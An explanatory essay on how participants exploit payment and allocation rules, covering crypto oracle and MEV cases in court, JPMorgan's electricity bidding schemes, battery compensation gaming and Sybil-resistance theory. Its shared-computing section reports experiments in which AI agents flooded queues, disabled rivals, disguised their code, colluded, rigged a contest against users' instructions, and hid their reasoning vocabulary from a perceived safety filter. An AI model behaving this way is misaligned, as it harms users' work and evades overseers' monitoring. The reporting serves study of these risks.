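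Multiplying the price in a constant-product pool by m means multiplying the dollars in it by √m. If the pool starts with D dollars, this costs

D(√m − 1).

The attacker spends $2 million on tokens, and the price rises to $9. Account A now shows a profit of 5 million × $8 = $40 million. Account B owes that amount but contains only $1 million, so the attacker abandons it. If the platform lends half of account A's apparent profit, the attacker can withdraw $20 million. The attacker has spent $4 million in total, even if the purchased tokens become worthless.

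Pushing the price higher makes the attack more profitable. Raising it to $25 would double the cost of the purchases to $4 million but triple the loan to $60 million. The attacker can continue until the platform has nothing left to lend. A deeper market makes the attack harder. With $100 million in the pool, the first price rise would cost $200 million, far more than the loan.

Eisenberg withdrew about $110 million and later returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, so he kept about $43 million before costs. Cointelegraph's *CFTC files suit against Avraham Eisenberg for market manipulation in Mango exploit* reports that he had negotiated to keep part of the money as a "white hat" bug bounty, a reward for finding a security flaw. Mango had no deposit close to this amount that it could confiscate.

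A lender can defend against this by averaging prices over several hours, which forces the attacker to keep the price high while other holders sell. But an average also reacts slowly to a real crash, when the lender most needs an up-to-date price. The lender can also cap the total it lends against each token, which limits the attacker's gain but also how much honest users can borrow. With a cap of $1 million, the attacker in the example would spend $4 million to borrow $1 million.

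Mango's operators paused and changed the platform after the exploit, according to a prosecution brief quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Deposits also plunged, leaving much less money to steal, so the absence of a second attack would be weak evidence that the changes worked.

### The two cases in court

| | Eisenberg | Peraire-Bueno brothers |
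|---|---|---|
| Exploit | October 2022 | April 2023 |
| Jury | Convicted on all three counts, April 2024 | Could not agree, November 2025 |
| Judge | Set aside two convictions and acquitted on the third, May 2025 | Acquitted both, November 2026 |

At Eisenberg's trial, the prosecutor Thomas Burnett told the court, "Just because something is possible doesn't make it legal" (Bathgate, Stansfield and Dube, 2024, *Rule of Law ‘1’, Code is Law ‘0’*). The opposing view, known as "code is law", holds that any transaction a decentralised system carries out is within that system's rules. The jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

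Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict a year later. He set aside the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors hadn't shown enough of a connection to New York, where they tried him. This left open whether Eisenberg had manipulated the market, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the government could retry him on those charges.

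The wire fraud acquittal depended on whether Eisenberg had made a material misrepresentation, a false statement that could influence the recipient's decision. Prosecutors argued that by pressing "borrow", he had implied that his collateral was valuable and that he would repay the loan. The judge disagreed because the platform measured the collateral itself and didn't require borrowers to promise repayment. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) quotes the finding that Mango had no "rules, instructions, or prohibitions about borrowing".

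The ruling was narrower than "code is law". WilmerHale notes that what Mango's code allowed did not excuse manipulation on other exchanges, and WeirFoulds, another law firm, cautions against reading the decision as a general endorsement of the doctrine.

The government appealed. In a brief of 22 December 2025, prosecutors argued that the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compared Mango's code to the software that banks use to approve loans. A false loan application is still harmful when a computer processes it, but the comparison is weaker on the value of the collateral, because a dishonest applicant gives the bank a false figure, whereas Mango took its figure from the market. The appeal was still open in early 2026. By then Eisenberg was serving a four-year sentence for possessing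 child sexual abuse material, which investigators had discovered when he was arrested over the exploit.

Prosecutors indicted the Peraire-Bueno brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud and related conspiracies. Hardly anyone disputed what they had done. The jury had to decide whether it was fraud against anyone, according to the crypto news site Blockworks. Unchained reports that the prosecution called it a "bait and switch" and the defence compared it to stealing a base in baseball.

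The trial ended on 7 November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. One juror told a prosecutor that the jury couldn't agree on how to apply the law. The two sides had also argued over whether the brothers had to know their conduct was illegal. Within days, prosecutors asked for a new trial as soon as February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says*, 2025), but Judge Jessica Clarke decided to rule first on the brothers' request for an acquittal.

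DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing in early 2026 at which Clarke asked whether the penalty for signing the false header worked like a rule. The brothers' lawyer said it was merely a "disincentive". If he was right, a validator could choose to break the commitment and pay 1 ETH. Prosecutors replied that, according to its specifications, MEV-Boost was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks. They also said the bots' owners would never have allowed the trades had they known what would happen.

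Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026 and closed the case. She reasoned that a trader who places a transaction in the public mempool doesn't promise anyone that it will end up in a block. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* reports her remark that no trader who does so would agree to be the victim of a sandwich attack. The relay never checked the false header fields, so in her view they could not have influenced what it did.

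Her reasoning about the header is awkward because the false header would have mattered to the relay's decision if the relay had checked the fields, but the relay would then have rejected it and the theft would have failed. Prosecutors could still argue that the relay released the block because it received a signed commitment that the brothers did not intend to keep. That argument was difficult to make because the signature was genuine and no terms of use specified what a signer was promising.

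Clarke also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The American ban on spoofing, by contrast, doesn't require prosecutors to prove a broken promise. Clarke described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", but said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or broken some other law.

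### What legal uncertainty does to the expected penalty

The protocol penalty in the brothers' case was $1,800, so almost all of the deterrence had to come from the courts. Suppose an exploit brings in $25 million. A convicted attacker would lose that money and serve a prison term that they would pay $30 million to avoid, for a total penalty of $55 million. If investigators identify 60% of such attackers and courts convict all of them, the expected penalty is 0.6 × $55 million = $33 million, which is more than the $25 million gain, so the attack is unprofitable. If the law is so unclear that half of the identified attackers go free, the expected penalty falls to $16.5 million and the attack becomes profitable.

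An acquittal doesn't reduce the penalty to zero, however. The brothers faced up to 20 years in prison and spent two and a half years under indictment. Foreign authorities had ordered a freeze on $3 million of the money. A small chance of prison might also deter a cautious attacker more than the average penalty suggests. Protos describes evidence including companies set up in advance, transfers through several wallets and an online search for "how to wash crypto", which suggests that the brothers took the legal risk seriously and went ahead anyway.

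Unclear law also puts honest participants at risk. Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* argued that a validator does not commit fraud merely by departing from the behaviour expected of an honest one. Coin Center, a crypto think tank, warned that a conviction would discourage people from taking part in these networks. Validators who change their software to earn more would have had to guess which changes a prosecutor might later call deception.

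Both judges gave weight to the absence of written terms, so operators could make the legal penalty more predictable by publishing some. A lender could require borrowers to promise repayment, and a relay could require proposers to promise to publish the block they sign for. Prosecutors could then cite a specific promise. But such terms work best where users must accept them before joining, and they do little against an attacker nobody can identify.

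## Electricity auctions: bids written to collect compensation

American electricity markets have written terms, known participants and a regulator with a broad ban on manipulation, all of which the judges found missing in the two crypto cases. Even so, a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan Chase collected tens of millions of dollars between 2010 and 2012 by writing bids that triggered a payment meant for power plants running at a loss.

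### How a grid operator decides which plants run

Power plants must produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment, so a grid operator coordinates them through two auctions. In the day-ahead auction, plant owners submit prices for each hour of the next day, and software picks the cheapest combination that meets expected demand and stays within the physical limits of plants and power lines. The real-time auction corrects this plan shortly before delivery. An owner who has sold energy a day ahead can then either produce it or buy it back at the real-time price. Owners of plants at the same location normally all receive the same market price, even if they bid less.

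Old steam plants can't run below a minimum output, and they change their output slowly. If the operator needs one for the evening peak, it may have to keep the plant running through hours when the market price doesn't cover the fuel. The operator therefore adds a make-whole payment, which covers the gap between the plant's bid and its market revenue. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs California's market, says that without these payments, plants would raise their bids to cover the risk of a loss and would have less reason to follow the operator's instructions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American regulator, reports this argument in *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2025).

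The operator calculates the payment as if bids reflected real costs. Suppose a plant can produce 100 MWh at a true cost of $30 per MWh, and the market price is $20. A plant that bids its true cost stays off. If the operator orders it to run anyway, it receives $2,000 from the market and $1,000 in compensation, and breaks even.

Another plant with the same costs bids low enough to get onto the schedule but claims a cost of $60. It receives $2,000 from the market and $4,000 in compensation against costs of $3,000, so it earns $3,000, while the honest plant would have earned nothing. For this to work, its bid must produce a low cost in the scheduling software but a high one in the compensation formula.

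### How JPMorgan's bids did both

JPMorgan acquired the right to sell the output of several old gas plants in Southern California when it bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. It owed about $170 million a year in rent for the plants, and running them usually cost more than the day-ahead price of $30 to $35 per MWh. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes 12 bidding strategies JPMorgan used in California and the Midwest.

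The first began in September 2010 at two plants in Huntington Beach. CAISO let each plant quote one price for its minimum output and another for anything above it. For the minimum of 91 MWh per hour, JPMorgan claimed about $8,200, or $90 per MWh. This was twice the estimated cost, the most that the rules allowed. For the remaining 134 MWh it bid −$30, which means that it offered to pay CAISO to take the energy. Over the plant's full output, the average price was

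($8,200 − $30 × 134) ÷ 225 = $18.58 per MWh.

That was well below the market price, so the software often scheduled the plant. JPMorgan then bid in the real-time auction to buy back everything above the minimum. It usually succeeded, so the plant produced only the expensive part of its offer.

The buy-back also set one factor in the compensation formula to zero. The factor measured how much of its scheduled energy above the minimum a plant had actually produced. At zero, it largely cancelled the effect of the −$30 bids, which would otherwise have reduced the compensation. It also let JPMorgan collect its full $90 claim on top of the market revenue for the same energy. One plant's accounts for 22 September 2010 show the result:

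| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales | $143,930 |
| Energy bought back | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| **Loss at market prices** | **−$34,605** |
| Compensation | $159,987 |
| **Profit before rent** | **$125,382** |

The plant needed $34,605 in compensation to break even, and JPMorgan received more than four times that. The two plants had run at a loss for the first eight months of 2010, but over the next six months they made $27 million before rent. According to an estimate in an internal spreadsheet, similar bids at all the California plants could bring in $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018, after rent.

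### One rule closed, another strategy opened

CAISO's market monitor, an independent unit that checks bids for manipulation, questioned the traders in March and April 2011. They replied that they wanted CAISO to schedule the plants, and did not mention compensation. CAISO changed the formula, effective 25 March. In early April, JPMorgan began bidding −$30 for the last hours of the evening and $999 for the hours after midnight.

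This worked because the software planned one day at a time. When the bids for the early morning arrived, CAISO had already committed itself to running the plants late that evening. They couldn't shut down instantly at midnight, so CAISO had to buy their output at $999 while they slowed down, although the market price was about $12. JPMorgan collected about $26 million in compensation in 11 weeks. Several other strategies also exploited the operators' duty to respect a plant's physical limits:

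| Date and market | Bids | Why the operator had to pay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010, Midwest | Win four evening hours, then raise the plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 and most of the next day's prices to $1,000 | The software would have kept the plant on for 16 more hours |
| January 2011, California | Accept any price every third hour and ask $73–98 in between | The plants couldn't change their output fast enough to drop out between the cheap hours |
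| April 2011, California | Sell a standby service for $1, then bid $999 for energy | The plants fell to their minimum output, too low to provide the service, so CAISO paid $999 to bring them back up |
| 2012, California | Accept any price for the hour before midnight and bid high for the other 23 | The plants had a minimum running time of 24 hours |

The Midwest scheme would have earned about $2.5 million in compensation for $123,000 worth of gas, but an employee of MISO, the grid operator there, intervened. JPMorgan's compliance staff had written that a 20-hour minimum violated MISO's rules. A later attempt that alternated high and low prices lost $139,000 in a day, because MISO's system withheld compensation for the hours in which the plant was only changing its output.

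The two operators requested five urgent rule changes in response to JPMorgan's bids. JPMorgan began 10 of its 12 strategies while FERC's enforcement staff were already investigating. The bank bid at cost from July 2011 to February 2012, then started again with new bidding patterns.

In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and the return of $125 million in alleged profits and interest. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied any violation, as JPMorgan Chase stressed in its announcement. FERC had also let CAISO reclaim what the flawed formula had overpaid JPMorgan and other sellers. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) put the expected amount at $52 million.

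If the gain is taken to be $125 million, a scheme that risks a $410 million bill is profitable on average only when the chance of that outcome is below 125/410, or about 30%. Detection was likely, because the operators kept a record of every bid. JPMorgan's legal position was less clear, because its California bids stayed within the permitted price range, much as Eisenberg's loans stayed within what Mango's software allowed. FERC argued that its ban on manipulation covers deceptive conduct even when no specific market rule forbids it, since no list of forbidden tactics could be complete. JPMorgan settled, so no court tested this argument against its bids.

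### Compensation based on the recipient's own figures

An operator can't simply abolish make-whole payments, because honest plants would then lose money by following its orders. But the payments ensure that a plant receives its asking price whenever that is above the market price. *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) notes that sellers who receive what they ask will ask for more than their costs. Agents have a similar incentive to overstate their losses to a mediator that writes contracts from their reports.

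A tighter cap on claims helps only if the operator can estimate costs accurately. If CAISO had capped claims at 110% of estimated cost, the dishonest plant in the example could have claimed $33 per MWh and earned $300 instead of $3,000. But if a jump in gas prices raised the true cost to $40 per MWh before CAISO updated its estimate, an honest plant that had to run would lose $700.

### Payments that would make honest bids best

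The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, removes the reason to exaggerate. The operator chooses the combination of plants with the lowest total cost according to their bids, and pays each chosen plant i

pᵢ = bᵢ + C₋ᵢ − C,

where bᵢ is the plant's bid for the energy it supplies, C is the total cost of the chosen combination, and C₋ᵢ is the lowest total cost without plant i. Since C includes bᵢ, the plant's own bid cancels out. It affects whether the plant runs but not how much it receives for a given schedule.

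Suppose the grid needs 100 MWh, one plant bids $3,000 and the next cheapest bids $5,000. The first plant receives $3,000 + $5,000 − $3,000 = $5,000. It would still receive $5,000 if it bid $4,000, and it would lose the sale if it bid more than $5,000. In the earlier example, other plants could supply the energy for $2,000. The plant with costs of $3,000 would receive $2,000 however it wrote its bid, so it would lose $1,000 by getting onto the schedule.

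However, VCG is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose the grid needs 200 MWh. Plant A offers all 200 for $10,000 and won't sell less. Plants B and C can each supply 100 MWh at a cost of $6,000. If everyone bids honestly, A wins and receives $12,000. If B and C agree to bid $1,000 each, they win, and each receives

$1,000 + $10,000 − $2,000 = $9,000.

Each plant makes a profit of $3,000, and the operator pays $18,000 instead of $12,000, for power that costs more to produce. A single owner of both plants could do the same by registering them as two independent sellers, which is a Sybil attack.

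The trick fails if A is willing to sell half its output for half the price. B and C would then receive only $5,000 each, less than their costs. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018) reports that VCG is certain to resist such schemes only under restrictive conditions on the bids and the grid's physical constraints, which power networks in general don't meet. Other payment rules can stop losing bidders from profiting this way, but they give up the guarantee that honest bids are best. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) points out that no auction can be expected to resist collusion among every possible group of bidders.

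VCG can also leave the operator short of money when buyers bid too. Suppose one buyer values 100 MWh at $5,000 and one plant can produce it for $3,000. To make honest bidding the best strategy for both, VCG pays the plant $5,000 and charges the buyer $3,000. The operator has to cover the $2,000 difference, and recovering it through a surcharge on customers would give them a new reason to misstate their demand.

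*Exploring Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* (2016) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It derives conditions under which bidders can't profit from false identities and tests the mechanism on data from Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator. But it mainly applies the mechanism to buying reserve power, a much narrower problem than scheduling a whole grid.

### Batteries that sell the same energy twice

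Battery capacity in CAISO's markets grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to more than 10,000 MW in October 2024. Batteries have no start-up costs or minimum output, but CAISO had extended its compensation rules to them. They received about $58 million under these rules from January 2022 to September 2024. According to FERC, that was about 8% of all such compensation, while batteries accounted for 1.7% of the energy.

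Suppose a battery sells 100 MWh a day ahead for delivery at 7 p.m. but discharges at 4 p.m. instead. It is empty at 7 p.m., so its owner has to buy the energy back. If the real-time price is $60/MWh at 4 p.m. and $40/MWh at 7 p.m., the owner gains $2,000. If the prices are $40 and $90, the owner loses $5,000, but compensation covers the loss if the battery has no other real-time income that day. CAISO's outside experts described this as "heads the storage resource operator wins, tails it does not lose". The battery's power is also unavailable in the evening, when the grid is most likely to need it.

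The owner can increase the compensation further by changing the bid. An empty battery can't discharge at any price, so its bid doesn't affect what it does. In *Comments of the Department of Market Monitoring* (2024), CAISO's market monitor calculated that lowering the bid from $20 to −$150 would add $170 per MWh to the battery's apparent costs.

Since December 2024, CAISO has compared each battery's bid with the day-ahead price, the real-time price and an estimate of the battery's own costs. When a battery buys energy back, the formula replaces any bid below all three figures with the lowest of them. If the lowest is $35, a bid of −$150 counts as $35.

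FERC called the change a reasonable first step. The monitor agreed that it would limit gaming but objected that owners who discharge too early would still get their losses back. CAISO had originally proposed to end compensation whenever a battery was too empty or too full to follow its schedule. In October 2025, market participants were still debating how far to cut the payments. In comments that CAISO (2025) published, an association of local electricity suppliers wanted the rules to depend on who caused the loss.

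Regulators have also punished individual battery owners. In April 2026, FERC approved a settlement with Terra-Gen, which owns two Californian wind farms with batteries. *Terra-Gen Fined $5M for Using Batteries to Manipulate CAISO Market* (Krause, 2026) reports a fine of nearly $5 million for repeated manipulation over almost two years. The company also agreed to return $681,007 plus interest (CAISO, *Allocation of Disgorged Funds from FERC Order Doc. IN26-2-000*, 2026). RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Fines on Batteries for Misleading Bids in CAISO* describes an earlier case, in which Sonoran West Solar Holdings submitted misleading figures for how much charge its batteries held at the start of the day, which led to undue compensation.

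### How monitors test bids now

Monitors compare bids with estimated costs and market prices, and refer suspicious patterns to FERC. A plant that keeps losing money at market prices but profits after compensation, as JPMorgan's did, is an obvious candidate for referral. FERC also receives trading records from exchanges and data on traders' financial positions, according to National Law Review's *FERC Rescinds the Longstanding Western Electricity Coordinating Council's Soft Price Cap* (2026). These can show whether a firm that loses money on its electricity bids stands to gain elsewhere.

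Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process* reports that CAISO chose to change the formula for batteries because proving intent is slow and expensive. A better formula reduces the attacker's gain without anyone having to prove intent.

Intent is harder to establish when software writes the bids, because a program rewarded for total revenue could learn to collect compensation without being told to. FERC published its first guidance on AI in energy trading in November 2026. Firms remain responsible for manipulation that an AI system recommends or carries out, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). FERC advises them to test AI-generated strategies on past market data, audit them regularly and keep the prompts and instructions used in training. Australia's energy regulator issued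 similar advice in August 2026. Mondaq's *Electricity Market Participants On Notice* reports that the regulator considers systems riskier if they send bids to the grid operator before the firm can check them. The regulator also wants firms to record the inputs and decision logic behind each automated change to a bid.

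## Shared computing: AI agents that flood a queue or multiply their identities

On many shared computers, a program can get more than its share of processing time, memory or bandwidth by making more requests or by posing as several users. These computers allocate resources without a market price, and their operators may not know how many separate users they have, whereas a grid operator knows which plants are bidding and pays for every unit they supply.

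### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

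A made-up example shows why each agent would do this. Ten agents share a system that gives each free slot to whichever request arrives next. The system could run 120 jobs a minute if it didn't also have to handle requests, but each request uses 0.3% of one second's capacity. The table covers one of the ten agents, A.

| Requests per second | A's jobs per minute | Jobs per minute for each other agent | Total |
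|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends 1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 116 |
| A sends 30, the others 1 | 81.5 | 2.7 | 106 |
| Everyone sends 30 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12 |
| A sends 1, the others 30 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 22 |

If the others hold back, agent A gets seven times as many jobs by flooding the queue. Once everyone floods it, requests use 90% of the system's capacity and each agent gets about a tenth as many jobs as it did at the start. But an agent that goes back to one request a second gets almost nothing, because the others take nearly every free slot.

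Agents running the same model are also likely to find the same trick at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game together, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Human users would probably discover flooding one by one, which would give the operator time to react.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but notes that whether this works would depend on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model is. An agreement doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so an agent still gains by breaking it. Agents can also use a forum to collude, as they did over a private channel in the same study's pricing experiment.

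In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that voluntary restraint fails because an organisation whose agents limit their use of a shared resource loses out to organisations whose agents don't. They cite simulations of fisheries and pastures in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.

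### Three agents, one server and three languages

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their goals conflict. It gave three copies of the same model access to a server running a Python program, and told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers ran this test 120 times with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

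With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The fourth group was runs that never settled. Mythos 5, the best performer, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

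The 98% figure doesn't show what happened before the truce. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents locked out their rivals first and let them back in later. By then, a real business might have lost a morning's work. A truce can also go against users' instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran the program best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned what their users had asked for. Copies of one model may also agree more readily than agents from rival companies would.

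Mythos 5 agents have also fought each other outside experiments. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its abilities and safety, describes an accident during internal use. Agents assigned to solve mathematics problems sometimes started in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on how many requests they could send. Although their goals didn't conflict, many of them stopped the other agents' programs and tried to protect their own. They gave programs misleading names and launched decoys. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was shutting them down because of words in their reasoning, and began to disguise their vocabulary.

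Nobody hired any of these agents to attack, so agents with a strong incentive could do at least this much harm. The results are a poor guide to how often such fights happen, because Anthropic deliberately chose goals that could not all succeed, and its monitoring of internal use found only the one case.

The fights over the server also depended on the agents' permissions. A rule for sharing a server does little if any user can switch it off, and one Mythos Preview agent noted that it had full administrator rights and could therefore revoke the others' access.

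### How a computing cluster divides its resources

The usual rule for sharing a single resource is max-min fairness. Everyone gets an equal share, except that users who want less get only what they want and the others split the rest equally. If one of three users wants 20% of a processor, the other two get 40% each.

Computing jobs need several resources at once, in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to such jobs. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of. The scheduler tries to equalise these fractions across users by giving the next task, whenever there is room, to the user whose fraction is smallest.

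The slides that Ghodsi and colleagues prepared on the method use a cluster with 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, so memory is dominant. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, so CPUs are dominant. If user 1 runs x tasks and user 2 runs y, equal dominant shares mean that

4x/18 = 3y/9,

and the CPUs run out when

x + 3y = 9.

The solution is x = 3 and y = 2. User 1 gets two thirds of the memory and user 2 gets two thirds of the CPUs.

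The slides also describe users who cheated earlier schedulers. One search company reserved machines for users who kept them busy enough (80% of the time, for example), so some users ran programs that did nothing but loop. Dominant resource fairness is meant to be strategy-proof, which here means that users can't increase their allocation by lying about what their tasks need.

Suppose user 1 claims to need 8 GB per task instead of 4. The scheduler then allots it 14.4 GB but only 1.8 CPUs, enough for 1.8 real tasks instead of 3. If user 1 claims to need only 2 GB, it gets 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB, enough for 2.25 tasks. (The method treats resources as divisible, so fractions of tasks are allowed.) Giving users equal budgets and letting them trade would use this cluster more fully, but it isn't strategy-proof, because user 2 could raise its share of the CPUs from 55% to 60% by claiming to need 2 GB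 per task instead of 1.

Computing clusters have widely adopted the method partly because of this guarantee, according to *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025). But *An Efficient and Fair Multi-Resource Allocation Mechanism for Heterogeneous Servers* (2017) leaves strategy-proofness out of its design because users of many private clouds cooperate. That assumption was reasonable for colleagues in one company, but working for the same company didn't ensure cooperation among Anthropic's maths agents.

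The guarantee covers lies about demand and takes the list of users as given. It doesn't stop anyone from flooding the scheduler with requests, shutting down other users' jobs or opening a second account. If user 1 in the example signs up twice and describes every task truthfully, the scheduler equalises three dominant shares instead of two, so user 1 runs about 4.2 tasks instead of 3 and user 2 runs about 1.4 instead of 2.

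### What a false identity has to cost

The damage grows with the number of false accounts. Suppose a system divides 100 units of computing equally among 10 users, so each gets 10. If one user adds 90 false accounts, each of the 100 accounts gets one unit. The attacker then gets 91 units, and the nine honest users get one each.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, analyse this kind of attack when each identity costs c to create. A player with x identities, facing y identities that belong to others, earns

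U = Rx/(x + y) − cx,

where R is the total to be shared. Here R is 100 and y is 9. Compared with using one identity, the attacker's gain is

(x − 1) × (90/(x + 9) − c).

The attack therefore pays only if c is less than 90/(x + 9).

| False identities | Attacker's units | Units per honest user | Identity cost that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 8.18 |
| 9 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 4.74 |
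| 90 | 91 | 1 | 0.90 |

A cost of 0.90 cancels the profit from 90 false identities, but the attacker can simply create fewer. With 22, the attacker receives 71.9 units and pays 19.8 for the identities, which is still 42 better than being honest. To remove the profit altogether, the cost has to cancel the gain from the very first false identity, which is the most valuable. For n users, that means

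c ≥ R(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)).

The cost has to be at least 8.18 units with 10 users, or 82% of an honest user's share, and at least 99.8% of that share with 1,000 users. If the operator charges this as a fee on every account, the fee takes most of an honest user's share, and nearly all of it when there are many users.

When all users behave strategically, a fee that is too low can leave them worse off than no fee. At a fee of 0.90 per identity, the stable outcome is for each of the ten users to run ten accounts. Each user still gets 10 units but has spent 8.1 on nine false identities.

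Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also study rules that reduce the total amount allocated as more participants appear, so that users gain nothing from false identities even when creating them is free. These rules waste resources. To ensure that a user never gains from a second account, they must cut everyone's share at least in half each time a participant joins. If a lone user would get 100 units, ten users could then get no more than 0.2 units each, leaving at least 98 of the 100 units unused.

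### Charging for access

An operator can also remove the advantage of having multiple identities by selling computing time. If users receive time in proportion to what they pay, someone who pays $10 gets the same amount through one account as through ten accounts that pay $1 each. Charging for every request would also discourage agents from flooding a queue. The charge would have to cover rejected requests, because otherwise an agent could send 30 requests a second and pay only for the ones that were accepted.

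A mathematical result explains why prices keep coming up as a defence. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) consider rules that always hand out the whole resource, treat everyone alike, charge nothing to people who place no value on it and give nobody a reason to misstate its value. They prove that the only such rule that is also Sybil-proof is a second-price auction in which the highest bidder gets everything. Lotteries and equal shares fail because an extra identity brings another chance of winning or another share.

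This defence has the strongest evidence of any, but it disadvantages small users. If a student values an hour on the cluster at $5 and a trading firm values it at $500, the student gets nothing. Concert organisers have the same problem. Some keep tickets cheap so that fans with little money have a chance, and resellers then use false identities to get around the limit on tickets per buyer.

The result doesn't extend to auctions that sell several identical items to bidders who each want only one, a setting closer to a cluster with many equal slots. Pan and colleagues also show that a lottery among bidders above a certain value can work if a false identity only has to be unprofitable on average and everyone else is honest. The second condition is hard to rely on where many users attack.

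### Deposits that honest users get back

A refundable deposit costs honest users less than a fee, but it deters false identities only if the operator can detect them. In the example with 10 users, deterring them takes an expected loss of at least 8.18 units per false identity. If the operator exposes one false account in five, the deposit has to be worth about 41 units, four times an honest user's share. A large firm can leave that much money idle, but a student may not be able to. If the operator also wrongly confiscates 5% of honest deposits, the average honest user loses about 2 of their 10 units.

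Ethereum's deposits, for example, didn't stop the brothers who robbed the sandwich bots from setting up 16 validators. The protocol allows one owner to run several validators, and the brothers' deposits gave them more chances to propose a block.

### Knowing who is behind an agent

The operator can address the problem directly by verifying identity. If it can enforce a limit of one account per person or firm, the attacker with 91 accounts is back to one account and 10 units. The check has to identify the agent's owner, because one owner can run a thousand copies of an agent, each with its own ID.

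Reid and colleagues describe a commercial system that already identifies AI agents, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the shop and the banks see that an AI agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. That ties the agent to someone a bank knows, though at launch only customers with certain cards from two banks could use it. Agent Pay wasn't designed to count how many agents one person runs.

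No central body has the authority to require IDs for agents on the open internet, so any scheme there covers only those who volunteer. Reid and colleagues call the infrastructure for identity and reputation largely immature. Compulsory IDs take away honest users' privacy and may shut out those without the right documents. Determined attackers can still borrow identities. Pan and colleagues note that a participant can ask a friend to take part on their behalf.

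### Limits on how much each user can ask for

Rate limits are the most direct defense against a flooded queue. In the example with ten agents, a cap of one request per second for each agent would keep the system at 116 jobs a minute. But a user with 30 accounts could still send 30 requests a second, so a rate limit's effectiveness depends on how well the operator can detect accounts that belong to the same user.

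Reid and colleagues cite research on shared resources, such as fisheries and pastures, as evidence that limits can work. Communities have sustained these resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offences. All three require the community to recognise its members, which is harder when the members are copies of a program.

Much of the burden of a daily cap falls on small users with irregular needs. A laboratory that needs the cluster for one day a month faces the same cap as a firm that uses it constantly. The operator could let users save unused allowance, but an attacker could then build up a reserve across many accounts and use it all at once.

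A single limit shared by everyone avoids the need to identify users but gives them a new reason to compete. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that share a daily allowance for an online service. Each agent uses it freely, so the allowance runs out early and even the agents that used little have to stop.

They also recommend circuit breakers that slow or pause the whole system when total use gets too high. They would keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them. Secrecy gives less protection against an attacker who wants to trigger a pause, for example to make a competitor miss a deadline. That attacker only has to keep increasing the load until the system stops.

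## Trading algorithms that learn to collude or manipulate

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Pricing software may have learned to do this at the German petrol stations where margins rose by 28%. In simulated financial markets, trading programs have learned similar behaviour, and some have learned to create price bubbles and profit from them. Competition authorities usually look for evidence of communication or shared intent, but there is none in these simulations.

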